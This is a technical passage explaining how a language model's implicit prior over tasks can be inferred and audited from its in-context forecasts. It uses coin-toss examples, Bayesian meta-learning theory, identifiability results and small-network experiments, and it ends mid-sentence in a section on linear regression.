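# Auditing the prior over tasks that an in-context learner takes from its training

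## In-context learning and the prior over tasks

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a task from its prompt alone. For example, if a prompt gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model continues in French. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, do not change. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, 2024) treats learning from worked examples as one part of a family of abilities that runs from basic language processing to the flexible use of new information.

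A few examples never fully determine the task. Three word pairs can fit both "translate into French" and "translate into French unless the word names an animal". A model that then translates "dog" behaves as if the simpler rule had been more probable from the start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that many functions agree on every example in a prompt but disagree on the next question, so any answer depends on both the prompt and an implicit prior from pretraining.

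That starting distribution over tasks is the model's task prior. If auditors knew it, they could predict what the model would do when given few examples or an odd instruction. But nobody writes it down during training. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the hidden variable behind in-context learning is defined only implicitly, and that researchers neither know nor control it.

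### A coin with two possible biases

A toy example helps introduce the vocabulary. A computer picks one of two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one that lands heads with probability 0.8. It tosses the chosen coin repeatedly, and before each toss a learner must state a probability for heads. The learner sees the result of each toss but isn't told which coin was chosen.

The task is the hidden rule that generates the observations, here the bias of the chosen coin. The prior is each coin's probability before any toss, here one half. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses if a given coin were the chosen one. A single head has likelihood 0.8 under one coin and 0.2 under the other. Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is each coin's probability given the tosses.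 The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast for the next toss, averaged over the coins using their posterior probabilities as weights.

Before any toss, the forecast for heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. After one head, the weight on the 0.8 coin rises to 0.8, and the forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Three heads in a row have likelihood 0.512 under the 0.8 coin and 0.008 under the 0.2 coin, so the posterior weight on the 0.8 coin is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 0.985, and the forecast is about 0.79.

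A different prior changes all of these numbers. The right half of the table shows a learner that starts with only a tenth of its weight on the 0.8 coin.

| Heads seen, no tails | Weight on 0.8 coin (prior 0.5) | Forecast for heads | Weight on 0.8 coin (prior 0.1) | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

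The gap between the two learners is 0.24 before the first toss and 0.06 after three heads. A prior has less effect as evidence accumulates, so it is easiest to detect with short prompts.

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, give a closed formula for the posterior weight in any mixture of two equally probable coins. For biases of 0.2 and 0.8 it reduces to a simple rule about odds, and an uneven prior only adds a constant factor:

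odds on the 0.8 coin = prior odds × 4^(heads − tails)

The learner infers the same thing from a head followed by a tail as from a tail followed by a head, because the tosses are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order.

A prior also determines which tasks have nonzero weight. A learner that treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally probable forecasts heads with probability (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). After three heads in a row, this is 0.80, almost the same as the two-coin learner's 0.79. After ten in a row, it is 0.92, which the two-coin learner can never reach because neither of its coins has a bias above 0.8.

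### Why log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

Meta-learning means training a model on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that under ideal conditions this training produces the forecasts above, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into the model. The training data must be generated by first drawing a task θ from a distribution P(θ), then drawing a sequence of observations x from P(x | θ).

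The model gives a probability to each next observation, and the product of these along a sequence is the probability π(x) that it gives to the whole sequence. Its log loss is −log π(x), which is small when the model gave high probability to what actually came. Averaged over both stages of the draw, the loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) · [−log π(x)]

The bracket does not contain θ. The model receives the sequence and no label for the task, so the task can affect the loss only through the data. One can therefore swap the two sums and gather everything that multiplies the bracket:

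−Σ_x P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ)

P(x) is the mixture distribution, the frequency with which x turns up in training when all tasks are pooled. The expression is the cross-entropy between P and π, and it splits into two terms:

(entropy of P) + KL(P ‖ π)

The entropy does not depend on the model. The KL divergence measures how far π is from P. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the minimum is at π = P. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, state that a model's excess loss over the best predictor that does not know the task equals this divergence.

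What remains is to read off the forecast for one step. Conditioning the mixture on the observations so far gives

P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past)

and this is the posterior predictive distribution. P(x) may look like a static average of the two coins, but its conditional probabilities shift with every toss.

Of 1,000 training sequences, 500 from each coin, about 500 begin with a head, 400 from the 0.8 coin and 100 from the 0.2 coin. Of those 500, about 320 + 20 = 340, or 68 per cent, continue with another head. A model only has to match these frequencies to make the Bayesian forecast, because the data already contain the update. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered. Any other forecast has a higher average loss. On the toss after a first head, the average loss is 0.904 bits for a forecast of 0.68, 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.962 bits for a forecast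 of 0.8, which treats the coin as known.

Each training step resets the model's memory to a fixed starting state, draws a task, generates a sequence from it, adds up the log loss along the sequence, and adjusts the weights a little. Ortega and colleagues used this procedure to train a network of 20 LSTM cells (a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step) on sequences of ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias. When they plotted the trained network's memory states, they found a lattice that closely resembled the one the theory predicts, in which sequences with the same number of heads and the same number of tails lead to the same point.

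Their analysis also gives a way to measure the strength of a prior in bits. Over a whole sequence, the ideal learner's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most −log₂ P(θ) bits, where P(θ) is the prior probability of the true task. This bound is 1 bit for a task with prior probability 1/2 and about 10 bits for a task with prior probability 1/1000.

All of this concerns the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. The network needs enough capacity to represent the best predictor and enough memory to keep the relevant counts, and the optimiser has to find the solution. Even then, behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how the network generalises. Genewein and colleagues also raise limited data and unfamiliar inputs as concerns for large models, but argue that better models should come closer to the Bayesian ideal.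 In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) ask which prior a trained network has actually acquired if it only approximates that ideal.

### From coins to documents

Language models do not train on labelled tasks, let alone on coins. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that ordinary text has the two-stage structure anyway. A short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, and a reader who has recognised the pattern predicts the next word better. In their model, each document begins with the draw of a latent concept, which then governs the statistics of the whole document. To predict text well, a language model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. Given a prompt of worked examples, it can do the same with the concept that the examples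 share:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the coin calculation with concepts in place of biases.

Prompts pose a problem that coins do not, because a prompt is an improbable document under every concept. No biography, for example, goes straight from "Albert Einstein was German" to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". The main theorem of Xie and colleagues gives a condition under which inference still succeeds. Each example provides a signal, which is the KL divergence between the true concept's predictions and a rival's, summed over the words of the example. Each join between examples adds a bounded error. If the signal exceeds the error for every rival, the rivals' likelihoods shrink exponentially relative to the true concept's, and the model's most probable answer converges to the correct one as examples accumulate. The theorem requires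 the prior to give some weight to every concept in the family. The sizes of those weights don't affect the result in the limit of infinitely many examples, but real prompts contain only a few, so the weights can still affect the answer.

To test the idea, the team built a synthetic corpus called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset). Its documents come from hidden Markov models, processes that move among unseen states with fixed transition probabilities and emit a symbol at each step. Each state in GINC pairs one of ten entities, comparable to "Einstein", with one of ten properties, comparable to "nationality". A ten-by-ten table gives the symbol that each pair emits. The entity stays the same from one step to the next with probability at least 0.9, while the property changes quickly. A concept is one matrix of transition probabilities between properties, so it determines which kind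 of fact tends to follow which. The corpus uses five concepts with equal probability and has 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million symbols.

The test prompts held between 0 and 64 examples, each 3 to 10 symbols long, and the model had to give the most probable last symbol of a new example. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples for both transformers and LSTMs. Extra examples didn't help when the team trained on a single concept. They also didn't help when the team replaced the concepts with random transitions, so variety alone was not enough. The models also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training family.

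These results support the claim that models infer a hidden concept when their training data contain one. They provide less evidence about the prior. Because the five concepts were equally frequent, GINC cannot show whether a model would initially favour a common concept over a rare one. The models trained on GINC were also not ideal Bayesian learners, since shuffling the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent.

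Evidence from real language models is more suggestive than decisive. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab relates the theory to an experiment by Min and colleagues, who replaced the correct answers in prompts with random ones from the same set of possible answers. Across 12 models and 26 datasets, performance fell only slightly. It fell much more when they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the answers with random English words. On the Bayesian reading, the models recognized a familiar task from the topic and format, and the prior supplied the pairing of inputs with answers. But a model that made little use of the answers in its prompt for some unrelated reason would produce the same result.

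### The "as if" reading

Ortega and colleagues write that meta-learned systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. A system can behave this way without storing a table of tasks and their probabilities. Zhao describes the process as amortised inference, in which training does the computation for inference once, and afterwards a single pass through the network approximates the answer that Bayes' rule would give, without applying the rule to an explicit prior.

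For example, a program could implement the two-coin learner with one counter, heads minus tails, and a table that lists the forecast for each value of the counter: 0.5 at zero, 0.68 at one, 0.79 at three. Its forecasts would be perfectly Bayesian, but it would have no entry for either coin and would not store the prior of one half anywhere. The learner with the skewed prior needs only a different table. Saying that its prior is 0.1 is a true and useful summary of how it responds, but searching the program for that number would not find it.

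Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) points out that any sufficiently flexible system will produce outputs consistent with probabilistic inference if it is trained on problems that such inference solves best. Whether the system's internal parts correspond to priors or likelihoods is a separate empirical question. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) likewise treats probabilistic models mainly as descriptions of what a system computes, which complement accounts of its mechanism.

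A prior that summarises a model's behaviour may not exist. If the model's answers follow no consistent pattern of updating, no prior describes them, and an auditor who fits one anyway will get a meaningless number.

### Training frequencies, architecture and post-training

The task prior is the starting weight that the trained learner's forecasts imply for each task, whereas the training task distribution is how often each task occurred in training. For example, if the computer picks the 0.8 coin for one training sequence in ten, that coin's training frequency is 0.1. The derivation above shows that the two are equal at the minimum of the loss, but a trained model's prior can differ from the training distribution and even give weight to tasks that never occurred in training.

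Such departures arise partly because a network is influenced by its inductive biases, or leanings towards some solutions over others, as well as by its data. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) notes that these biases come from the choice of architecture and learning algorithm. On GINC, with the smallest vocabulary and the longest prompts, a four-layer transformer reached 60 per cent accuracy, while an LSTM of about the same size reached 96 per cent on identical data. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may resemble hidden Markov models more closely. Inductive biases help form the task prior, but a behavioural audit measures only their combined effect with the data. Separating the two influences takes a comparison like the one on GINC, with the data held fixed.

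*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, uses "base" for models that have only learned to predict text and "instruct" for models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. This further training, or post-training, can change a prior in ways that a prompt cannot. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on coins of every bias and tried to turn them into the two-coin learner, which expects a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. They could do this by adjusting the weights but not with any prompt, because more tosses push such a network towards a single bias and never towards two.

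In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, as redistributing probability among behaviours the model already has from pretraining. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do so reliably, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never did. Reinforcement learning can teach even behaviours that start near zero if near misses earn partial credit. What a model favours before post-training therefore influences what it favours afterwards but does not fully determine it.

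Post-training can make a model rely less on one kind of prior and more on another. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), twelve of thirteen models with extra training in reasoning or mathematics relied less on raw word frequency than their base models did, by 2.5 to 79 per cent. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models were worse at following examples with deliberately reversed labels, which suggests that they relied more on the labels' usual meanings. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told models how common AI-written texts were and asked them to judge individual texts. Base models shifted their answers by less than the stated rate warranted, and most post-trained models by more. None of these studies measures a prior over tasks directly, but together they are reason enough not to assume that an audit of a base model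 applies to its post-trained version.

### What an audit asks

An auditor of a task prior tries to find out which tasks a model favours before it sees any evidence, how strongly it favours them, and what that predicts about behaviour the auditor has not yet seen. The coin learner with the skewed prior favours the 0.2 coin at odds of nine to one. Each surplus head multiplies the odds on the other coin by four, so the learner stops favouring the 0.2 coin after two surplus heads. An auditor who has worked this out from the learner's first two forecasts can predict that, after three heads, it will give heads a probability of 0.73 on the next toss, and can then test that prediction.

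*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) models a language model's answers as the product of one hidden prior, shared by all prompts, and separate evidence from each prompt. Inferring the prior is useful because a shared prior can be used to predict answers to new prompts, whereas a separate prior for each prompt would only redescribe the answers already collected.

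Instructions fit the same scheme if we treat a written task description as a direct observation of the hidden concept, as the Stanford AI Lab post suggests. An unusual instruction is then evidence for a task with little prior weight, and that evidence must outweigh the higher prior on more familiar tasks. If a task has no prior weight, no prompt can lead an ideal Bayesian predictor to infer it.

Knowing the prior can also change which prompt one chooses. Wenliang and colleagues considered a predictor trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.7 and searched for the prompt that best makes it behave like the 0.7 coin. The best prompt is an unbroken run of heads, because no other sequence rules out the 0.2 coin as fast. A 0.7 coin seldom produces such a run, so a prompt with seven heads in ten tosses seems more natural, but it works less well.

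## What answers can reveal about a prior, and what they cannot

Before choosing a method, an auditor has to decide which features of a prior to look for. A feature is identifiable if observable behaviour determines it uniquely. Some features would not be identifiable even in a perfect Bayesian learner with no noise or training error. If two learners with different priors answer every question in an audit identically, repeating the questions cannot distinguish them.

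### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti's theorem concerns infinite sequences of observations whose order carries no information. Anyone who forecasts such a sequence coherently behaves as if a hidden long-run frequency had been drawn from a prior and each observation had then been generated independently at that frequency. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with draws from an urn that holds balls of two colours. The urn's composition is fixed and nobody picked it at random, but a forecaster who treats the order of the draws as uninformative assigns the same probabilities as one who thinks the composition came from a prior.

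For a coin with bias θ and prior π, the theorem gives every sequence of n tosses with h heads the probability

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n − h) dπ(θ)

Only one π satisfies this equation for every finite sequence. In each infinite sequence, the share of heads converges to some value, and π is the distribution of that value. An auditor who knew a learner's forecast after every possible history could multiply the forecasts along each finite sequence to get its probability, and these probabilities together determine the prior.

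De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that finite sequences require a separate theorem. If an urn holds one white and one black ball and we draw both without replacement, white-black and black-white each have probability one half, so the order carries no information. But no prior over biases can reproduce these probabilities, because every such prior gives a positive probability to white-white, black-black or both. Language models have finite context windows, so an auditor who relies on the theorem assumes that the model's behaviour would extend coherently to sequences of any length.

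Order also matters in most text. The worked examples in a prompt may be exchangeable even though the words inside each example are not. For sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it, Aswadi and colleagues use a related theorem by Diaconis and Freedman. The theorem uses counts of the transitions between symbols instead of counts of the symbols, and the hidden task becomes a table of transition probabilities. It also requires every symbol to keep recurring.

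### What a few tosses leave open

Short sequences reveal much less about the prior. For example, one learner might treat every bias between 0 and 1 as equally probable, while another puts half its weight on a bias of 0.2113 and half on a bias of 0.7887. Despite their different priors, both learners assign the same probability to every sequence of up to three tosses.

| Sequence | Uniform prior | Two-point prior |
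|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| HH | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| HHH | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| HHT | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| HHHH | 0.2000 | 0.1944 |
| HHHT | 0.0500 | 0.0556 |
| HHTT | 0.0333 | 0.0278 |

The reason lies in the moments of the prior. The k-th moment, m_k, is the average of θ^k under the prior, which is also the probability of k heads in a row. The probability of any other sequence is a sum and difference of moments. For two heads and a tail, for example, it is the average of θ²(1 − θ), or m₂ − m₃. A sequence of n tosses never involves a power of θ above n, so n tosses reveal the first n moments of the prior and nothing else. The uniform prior has moments 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The two-point prior has 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 7/36. (The exact positions of its spikes are 1/2 ± 1/(2√3), which is what makes the first three moments match.)

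An auditor who can read a learner's probabilities directly can multiply its forecasts for heads after zero, one, two and three heads to get the fourth moment of its prior. For the uniform learner, this is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 0.2. For the two-point learner, the last factor is 7/9 instead of 4/5. If the learner is exactly exchangeable, the auditor therefore needs only the n forecasts along an unbroken run of heads to learn everything that sequences of n tosses can reveal about the prior.

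Auditors who see only sampled outcomes need many samples to tell the two priors apart. At four tosses, the priors differ most clearly in the chance of exactly two heads in any order, which is 0.200 under the uniform prior and 0.167 under the other. That gap reaches two standard errors after about 600 sampled sequences.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, worked out how the limit changes with length. They considered many coins with different biases, each tossed t times, and asked how well one can recover the distribution of biases. An auditor who has a model generate many short sequences faces the same problem, with each sequence serving as one coin's tosses. They measured error as the average distance that probability must move to turn the estimate into the true distribution. For every t, there are distributions that share their first t moments but are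 at least 1/(2t) apart, so no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many coins it uses. Their own method achieves an error of at most about π/t given enough coins, but the number of coins this guarantee requires grows exponentially with t.

With ten tosses per sequence, no method can guarantee an error below 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recording the share of heads in each sequence does worse, because its error shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is the number of tosses per sequence. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) shows that choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable also achieves an error of order 1/t, as long as t is at most on the order of the logarithm of the number of coins. For longer sequences, estimating the moments one by one fails because estimates of the high moments vary too much.

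### One answer, many posteriors

A single forecast is even less informative than a short sequence. A learner that forecasts heads with probability 0.5 may be certain that the coin is fair, or it may give equal weight to a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. After seeing one head, the first learner would still forecast 0.5, but the second would forecast 1. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) make the general point in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that one-step forecasts from a given prompt do not identify the learner's distribution over coin biases, but whole continuations do.

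In a regression example from Aswadi and colleagues, the task is a pair of coefficients (w₁, w₂), and the learner has seen one observation, in which the input (1, 1) produced the output 1. The coefficients must therefore sum to roughly 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a single ridge centred on (0.5, 0.5). Under a spike-and-slab prior, which gives extra weight to coefficients at or near zero, the posterior is concentrated around (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its mean is also (0.5, 0.5).

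Suppose both learners now receive the input (1, −1). The output is w₁ − w₂, and its mean is zero under both posteriors. But the first learner's predictive distribution has one peak, at zero, while the second's has two, one on either side of zero. An audit can therefore distinguish the learners if it records the full predictive distribution, but not if it scores only the mean prediction, as squared error does.

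Aswadi and colleagues add that full distributions do not always help. When the observations are symbols from a finite alphabet, the forecast for the next symbol depends only on the posterior mean, so different posteriors with the same mean produce the same forecast. This is a problem for any limited set of prompts, but two different priors can't give the same forecasts after every possible history, because de Finetti's theorem implies that such priors are identical.

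A model's choices reveal less about its prior than its forecasts do. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend one of three flights after watching a user choose. The user has a hidden weight between −1 and 1 for each of four features, such as price, and a flight's value is the weighted sum of its features. An ideal assistant therefore needs only the average of each weight under its beliefs. An assistant that is certain the user ignores price recommends the same flight as one that thinks the user is equally likely to love or hate high prices.

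The study also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to decode what each model had inferred about the user. A closer match between these decoded beliefs and the ideal assistant's did not significantly predict a closer match between their choice probabilities. Imperfect probes may explain part of this result, but it is still a reason to be careful about inferring a model's beliefs from its recommendations.

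### When the likelihood is unknown

In the coin example, a task is just a frequency, so the auditor knows its likelihood. But most audits concern tasks such as "translate into French" or "sort by length", and the auditor doesn't know what probability the model assigns to a given example under each task. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* attributes this difficulty to training, which fits predictions directly, so nobody controls how the result divides into prior and likelihood.

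Suppose that after one example a model favours rule A over rule B at odds of two to one. Those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior may be even and the example favour A by two to one, or the prior may favour A by eight to one and the example favour B by four to one. One prompt cannot separate these explanations, but adding a second example with the same likelihood ratio can, because the odds become four to one in the first case and one to two in the second. If every example has the same likelihood ratio, the log odds form a straight line in the number of examples, with the log prior odds as the intercept and the log likelihood ratio as the slope.

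This works only if every example counts equally. A model that gives repeated examples less weight would produce a curve, and a straight line through two of its points would have the wrong intercept. The auditor can detect the curvature by testing three or more context lengths.

The same ambiguity affects models fitted to answers from many prompts, such as the one in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, which combines a shared prior with separate evidence for each prompt. Multiplying an answer's prior weight by a constant and dividing its evidence from every prompt by the same constant leaves the fit unchanged. The method has to take the evidence terms as given, so any error they share ends up in the estimated prior.

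Psychologists have a longer history with this problem, since they infer priors from people's judgements of things like the angle of a line. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, asked when behaviour fixes three components: the prior, the precision with which the senses encode each stimulus, and the loss function, which is the cost that the observer assigns to errors. They assumed small noise and a loss equal to the size of the error raised to some power p. If p is known, behaviour identifies both the prior and the encoding. If p is unknown and the noise has the same strength throughout, behaviour still identifies the encoding but not the prior. An observer with exponent p₁ then behaves exactly like one with exponent p₂ and the altered prior

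prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

where J(θ) measures the precision of encoding at stimulus θ. For example, an analyst who assumes p = 4 when the truth is p = 2 will overstate the prior by a factor of two wherever J is four times as high as elsewhere. Hahn and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials from an observer with a flat prior and fitted models with several exponents. The models predicted held-out trials equally well, but those with the wrong exponent recovered priors that were not flat.

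Varying the strength of the evidence usually removes the ambiguity between combinations of prior and loss, because the wrong combinations predict the wrong change in bias from one condition to the next. The experimenter needs to know only that the noise differs between conditions, not how strong it is in each. Auditors of language models can likewise vary the number or clarity of examples, but the proof covers perception of a single quantity and does not automatically extend to language models.

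In a language model, the rule that turns forecasts into answers plays the role of the loss function. A model that always gives its most probable answer looks more certain than one that samples in proportion to probability. Tsvilodub and colleagues found their models more decisive than the ideal assistant and had to adjust the assistant's decision rule before comparing the two. Reading token probabilities partly avoids this problem. Audits of goals also have a separate unknown, because a model may pursue a goal imperfectly.

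### Tasks that nobody listed

The hypothesis space is the set of tasks that the auditor allows to have weight in the prior. A fitting procedure will divide all the weight among these tasks, even if the set is incomplete.

Suppose a model's true prior is 0.6 on rule A, 0.3 on rule B and 0.1 on rule C, and the auditor lists only A and B. If C produces recognisably different answers, the auditor can set those answers aside and still recover the correct two-to-one ratio of A to B. If C agrees with B on every test question, the auditor will attribute C's weight to B and estimate the ratio as three to two. The answers would not reveal this mistake. To find it, the auditor would have to think of C and then ask a question on which B and C disagree.

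The coin example shows how an auditor can discover that a list of tasks is incomplete. An auditor who allows only biases of 0.2113 and 0.7887 will fit the uniform learner perfectly up to three tosses. After ten heads in a row, though, the learner forecasts heads with probability 0.92, while the fitted model cannot go above 0.7887. Longer contexts expose the error because they can push the learner towards tasks outside the list.

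The auditor also partly decides how to divide the prior into tasks. For example, suppose one family of coins leans towards heads, with density 2θ over the probability of heads θ, and another leans towards tails, with density 2(1 − θ). A learner that gives each family probability one half has an overall density of θ + (1 − θ) = 1, which is the uniform prior, so it behaves the same as a learner with a single family of coins and a uniform prior. The auditor can identify the prior over biases from the learner's answers, but not the prior over families. The heads-leaning family has a probability only after the auditor has defined the families.

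Limited access to a model can also hide weight. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that a service may disclose only the largest few probabilities at each token, and that the omitted continuations do not have probability zero. If the five disclosed tokens have a total probability of 0.93 and the smallest has 0.04, no single hidden token can exceed 0.04. But several hidden tokens could begin answers to the same unlisted task, and that task might then have the entire remaining 0.07.

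### Why the prior shows best in short contexts

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, proved how fast a Bayesian learner works out which type of task it faces. In their setting, the prior first selects one of T task types, such as linear regression, and then a particular function of that type. They compared the ideal learner's expected squared error after k examples with the minimax risk of the true type, which is the best worst-case error achievable by a predictor that knows the type. The first exceeds the second by at most

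5B² × [ ((1 − α)/α) × e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) × e^(−Ck) ]

Here α is the prior probability of the true type, and B bounds the functions' values. D is the smallest average evidence that one example provides against any wrong type, and C also depends on how much that evidence varies. Both terms shrink exponentially with k. The prior enters only through the factor (1 − α)/α, which is 1 when α is 0.5 and 99 when α is 0.01. If D is 1, about nine more examples offset this difference.

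The proof assumes that every example is, on average, evidence against every wrong type, and that misleading examples are not too extreme. If two types make the same predictions on the inputs in the prompt, D is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks. After a few examples, its error approached that of a Bayesian predictor that knew the type in advance. In a harder test with three types, more noise slowed this convergence. They conclude that benchmarks with few examples mainly measure how well a model distinguishes tasks.

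The advice to look for a prior in short prompts therefore applies to whole task types as well as to single coins. But even in a prompt with no examples, the wording is evidence about the task.

Short contexts can reveal which tasks have high prior weight, but finding a task with low prior weight takes a longer context that fits it. For example, a learner might give probability 0.999 to a fair coin and 0.001 to a two-headed one. Its first forecast for heads is 0.5005, which few audits could distinguish from 0.5. After ten heads in a row, the probability of the two-headed coin rises to 0.51 and the forecast for heads rises to 0.75.

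How much a long sequence reveals about the prior depends on whether the auditor or the learner produces it. A long sequence supplied by the auditor identifies the task, so the learner's later forecasts barely depend on the prior. When the learner generates a long sequence from an empty prompt, the task that emerges is itself a draw from the prior, which is the idea behind predictive Monte Carlo. This is consistent with the moment example, in which only longer sequences separated the priors.

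### What to write down before probing

An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the answers can defend almost any claim about the prior, for instance by adjusting the likelihood until the preferred prior fits. The table shows what a written plan might contain for a coin learner and which results would count against each choice.

| Choice | Entry for a coin audit | Sign that the choice was wrong |
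|---|---|---|
| Unit of observation | One toss, order irrelevant | Forecasts change when the same tosses come in a different order |
| Hypothesis space | Biases from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, plus "none of these" | "None of these" gains weight as contexts grow |
| Likelihood | Independent tosses, all counted equally | Log odds bend as evidence accumulates |
| Recorded answer | Probability of heads, not just the favoured side | The estimated prior changes with the sampling settings |
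| Context lengths | Every length from 0 to 10 tosses | Short and long contexts give different priors |
| Resolution | The first eleven moments | Clearly different priors fit equally well |

The forecasts can resolve eleven moments of the prior because the forecast made after ten tosses concerns the eleventh toss. Before querying any model, the auditor can test the plan by simulating learners with rival priors and checking that the planned prompts tell them apart. A plan that stopped at forecasts after two tosses would fail this test for the uniform and two-point priors, since their forecasts first differ after the third toss.

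## Which prior a model takes from its training: tests with known tasks

Nobody knows exactly which tasks the training text of a large language model contained, or how often, so an auditor who recovers a prior from such a model has nothing to check it against. With a small model trained from scratch, the auditor chooses the training tasks and can compute what an ideal Bayesian learner would forecast after any prompt, then compare the network's forecast with it. Later sections use such tests to judge whether two audit methods work: sampling from a model's own output and curve fits on GINC. The tests also show how closely a trained network's task prior follows its training task distribution. In small models the match is sometimes almost exact and sometimes poor.

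### Coins again, with real networks

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran the coin example on transformers. They trained one two-layer model on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, equally often, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each training sequence used a newly drawn coin. They then tested both models on the same sequences, all from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. The first model has the better prior for these sequences, and the gap in total loss between the models measures the benefit of that prior. Over 256 predictions, the gap was 2.293 bits for the transformers and 2.290 bits for the two corresponding Bayesian predictors, each with a standard error of 0.015.

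One can almost get this number by hand. Compared with someone who knows the coin, the two-coin learner loses 1 bit, as its prior of one half implies. The learner with the uniform prior has to estimate a bias, which over n tosses costs about

log₂(n + 1) − ½ log₂(2πe × n × 0.2 × 0.8)

bits. For the 257 tosses in each test sequence this is 3.28 bits, and the difference is 2.28. (The experiment did not score the first toss, but both learners forecast 0.5 for it anyway.)

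The match was worse when the training sequences had a structure that was not visible in the symbols themselves. In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden coordinates that changed independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol more than a predictor that was given the source. The excess loss is 0.124 for a Bayesian predictor whose prior omits the coordinates and 0.038 for one whose prior includes them. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040. A network that is too small or too briefly trained can therefore behave like a learner with a vaguer prior than its data would support.

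Feder and Urbanke also tested whether the inherited prior predicts behaviour outside the training family. They took a transformer trained on pairs with a known code and scrambled the labels of the test symbols without warning. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior can never recover from this, because that prior gives the scrambled source no weight. For one version of the test, they calculated a permanent loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was 2.309 and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299. They caution that agreement in loss does not show that the network computes a posterior, only that it behaves as if it did.

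### Linear regression with a finite list of tasks

Fresh coins are an idealized setting, because a real training set holds a finite collection of tasks that recur. A network could learn a prior over exactly those tasks or a broader prior over tasks of the same kind. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to distinguish the two in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

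A task in their experiment is a vector w of eight numbers. Each example consists of an input x, also eight numbers, and an output y = w · x + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25. A sequence holds 16 examples of one task, and the transformer predicts each output from the examples before it and the current input. Before training, the team drew M task vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and kept them fixed. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, chosen with equal probability, with new inputs and noise. The main model had 8 layers and trained on 128 million sequences, which is 2 million per task when M is 64 and about 3,900 when M is 32,768.

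Two reference estimators show what each prior would lead to. The discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, has a prior of 1/M on each training task and nothing anywhere else. After some examples (x_j, y_j), it computes

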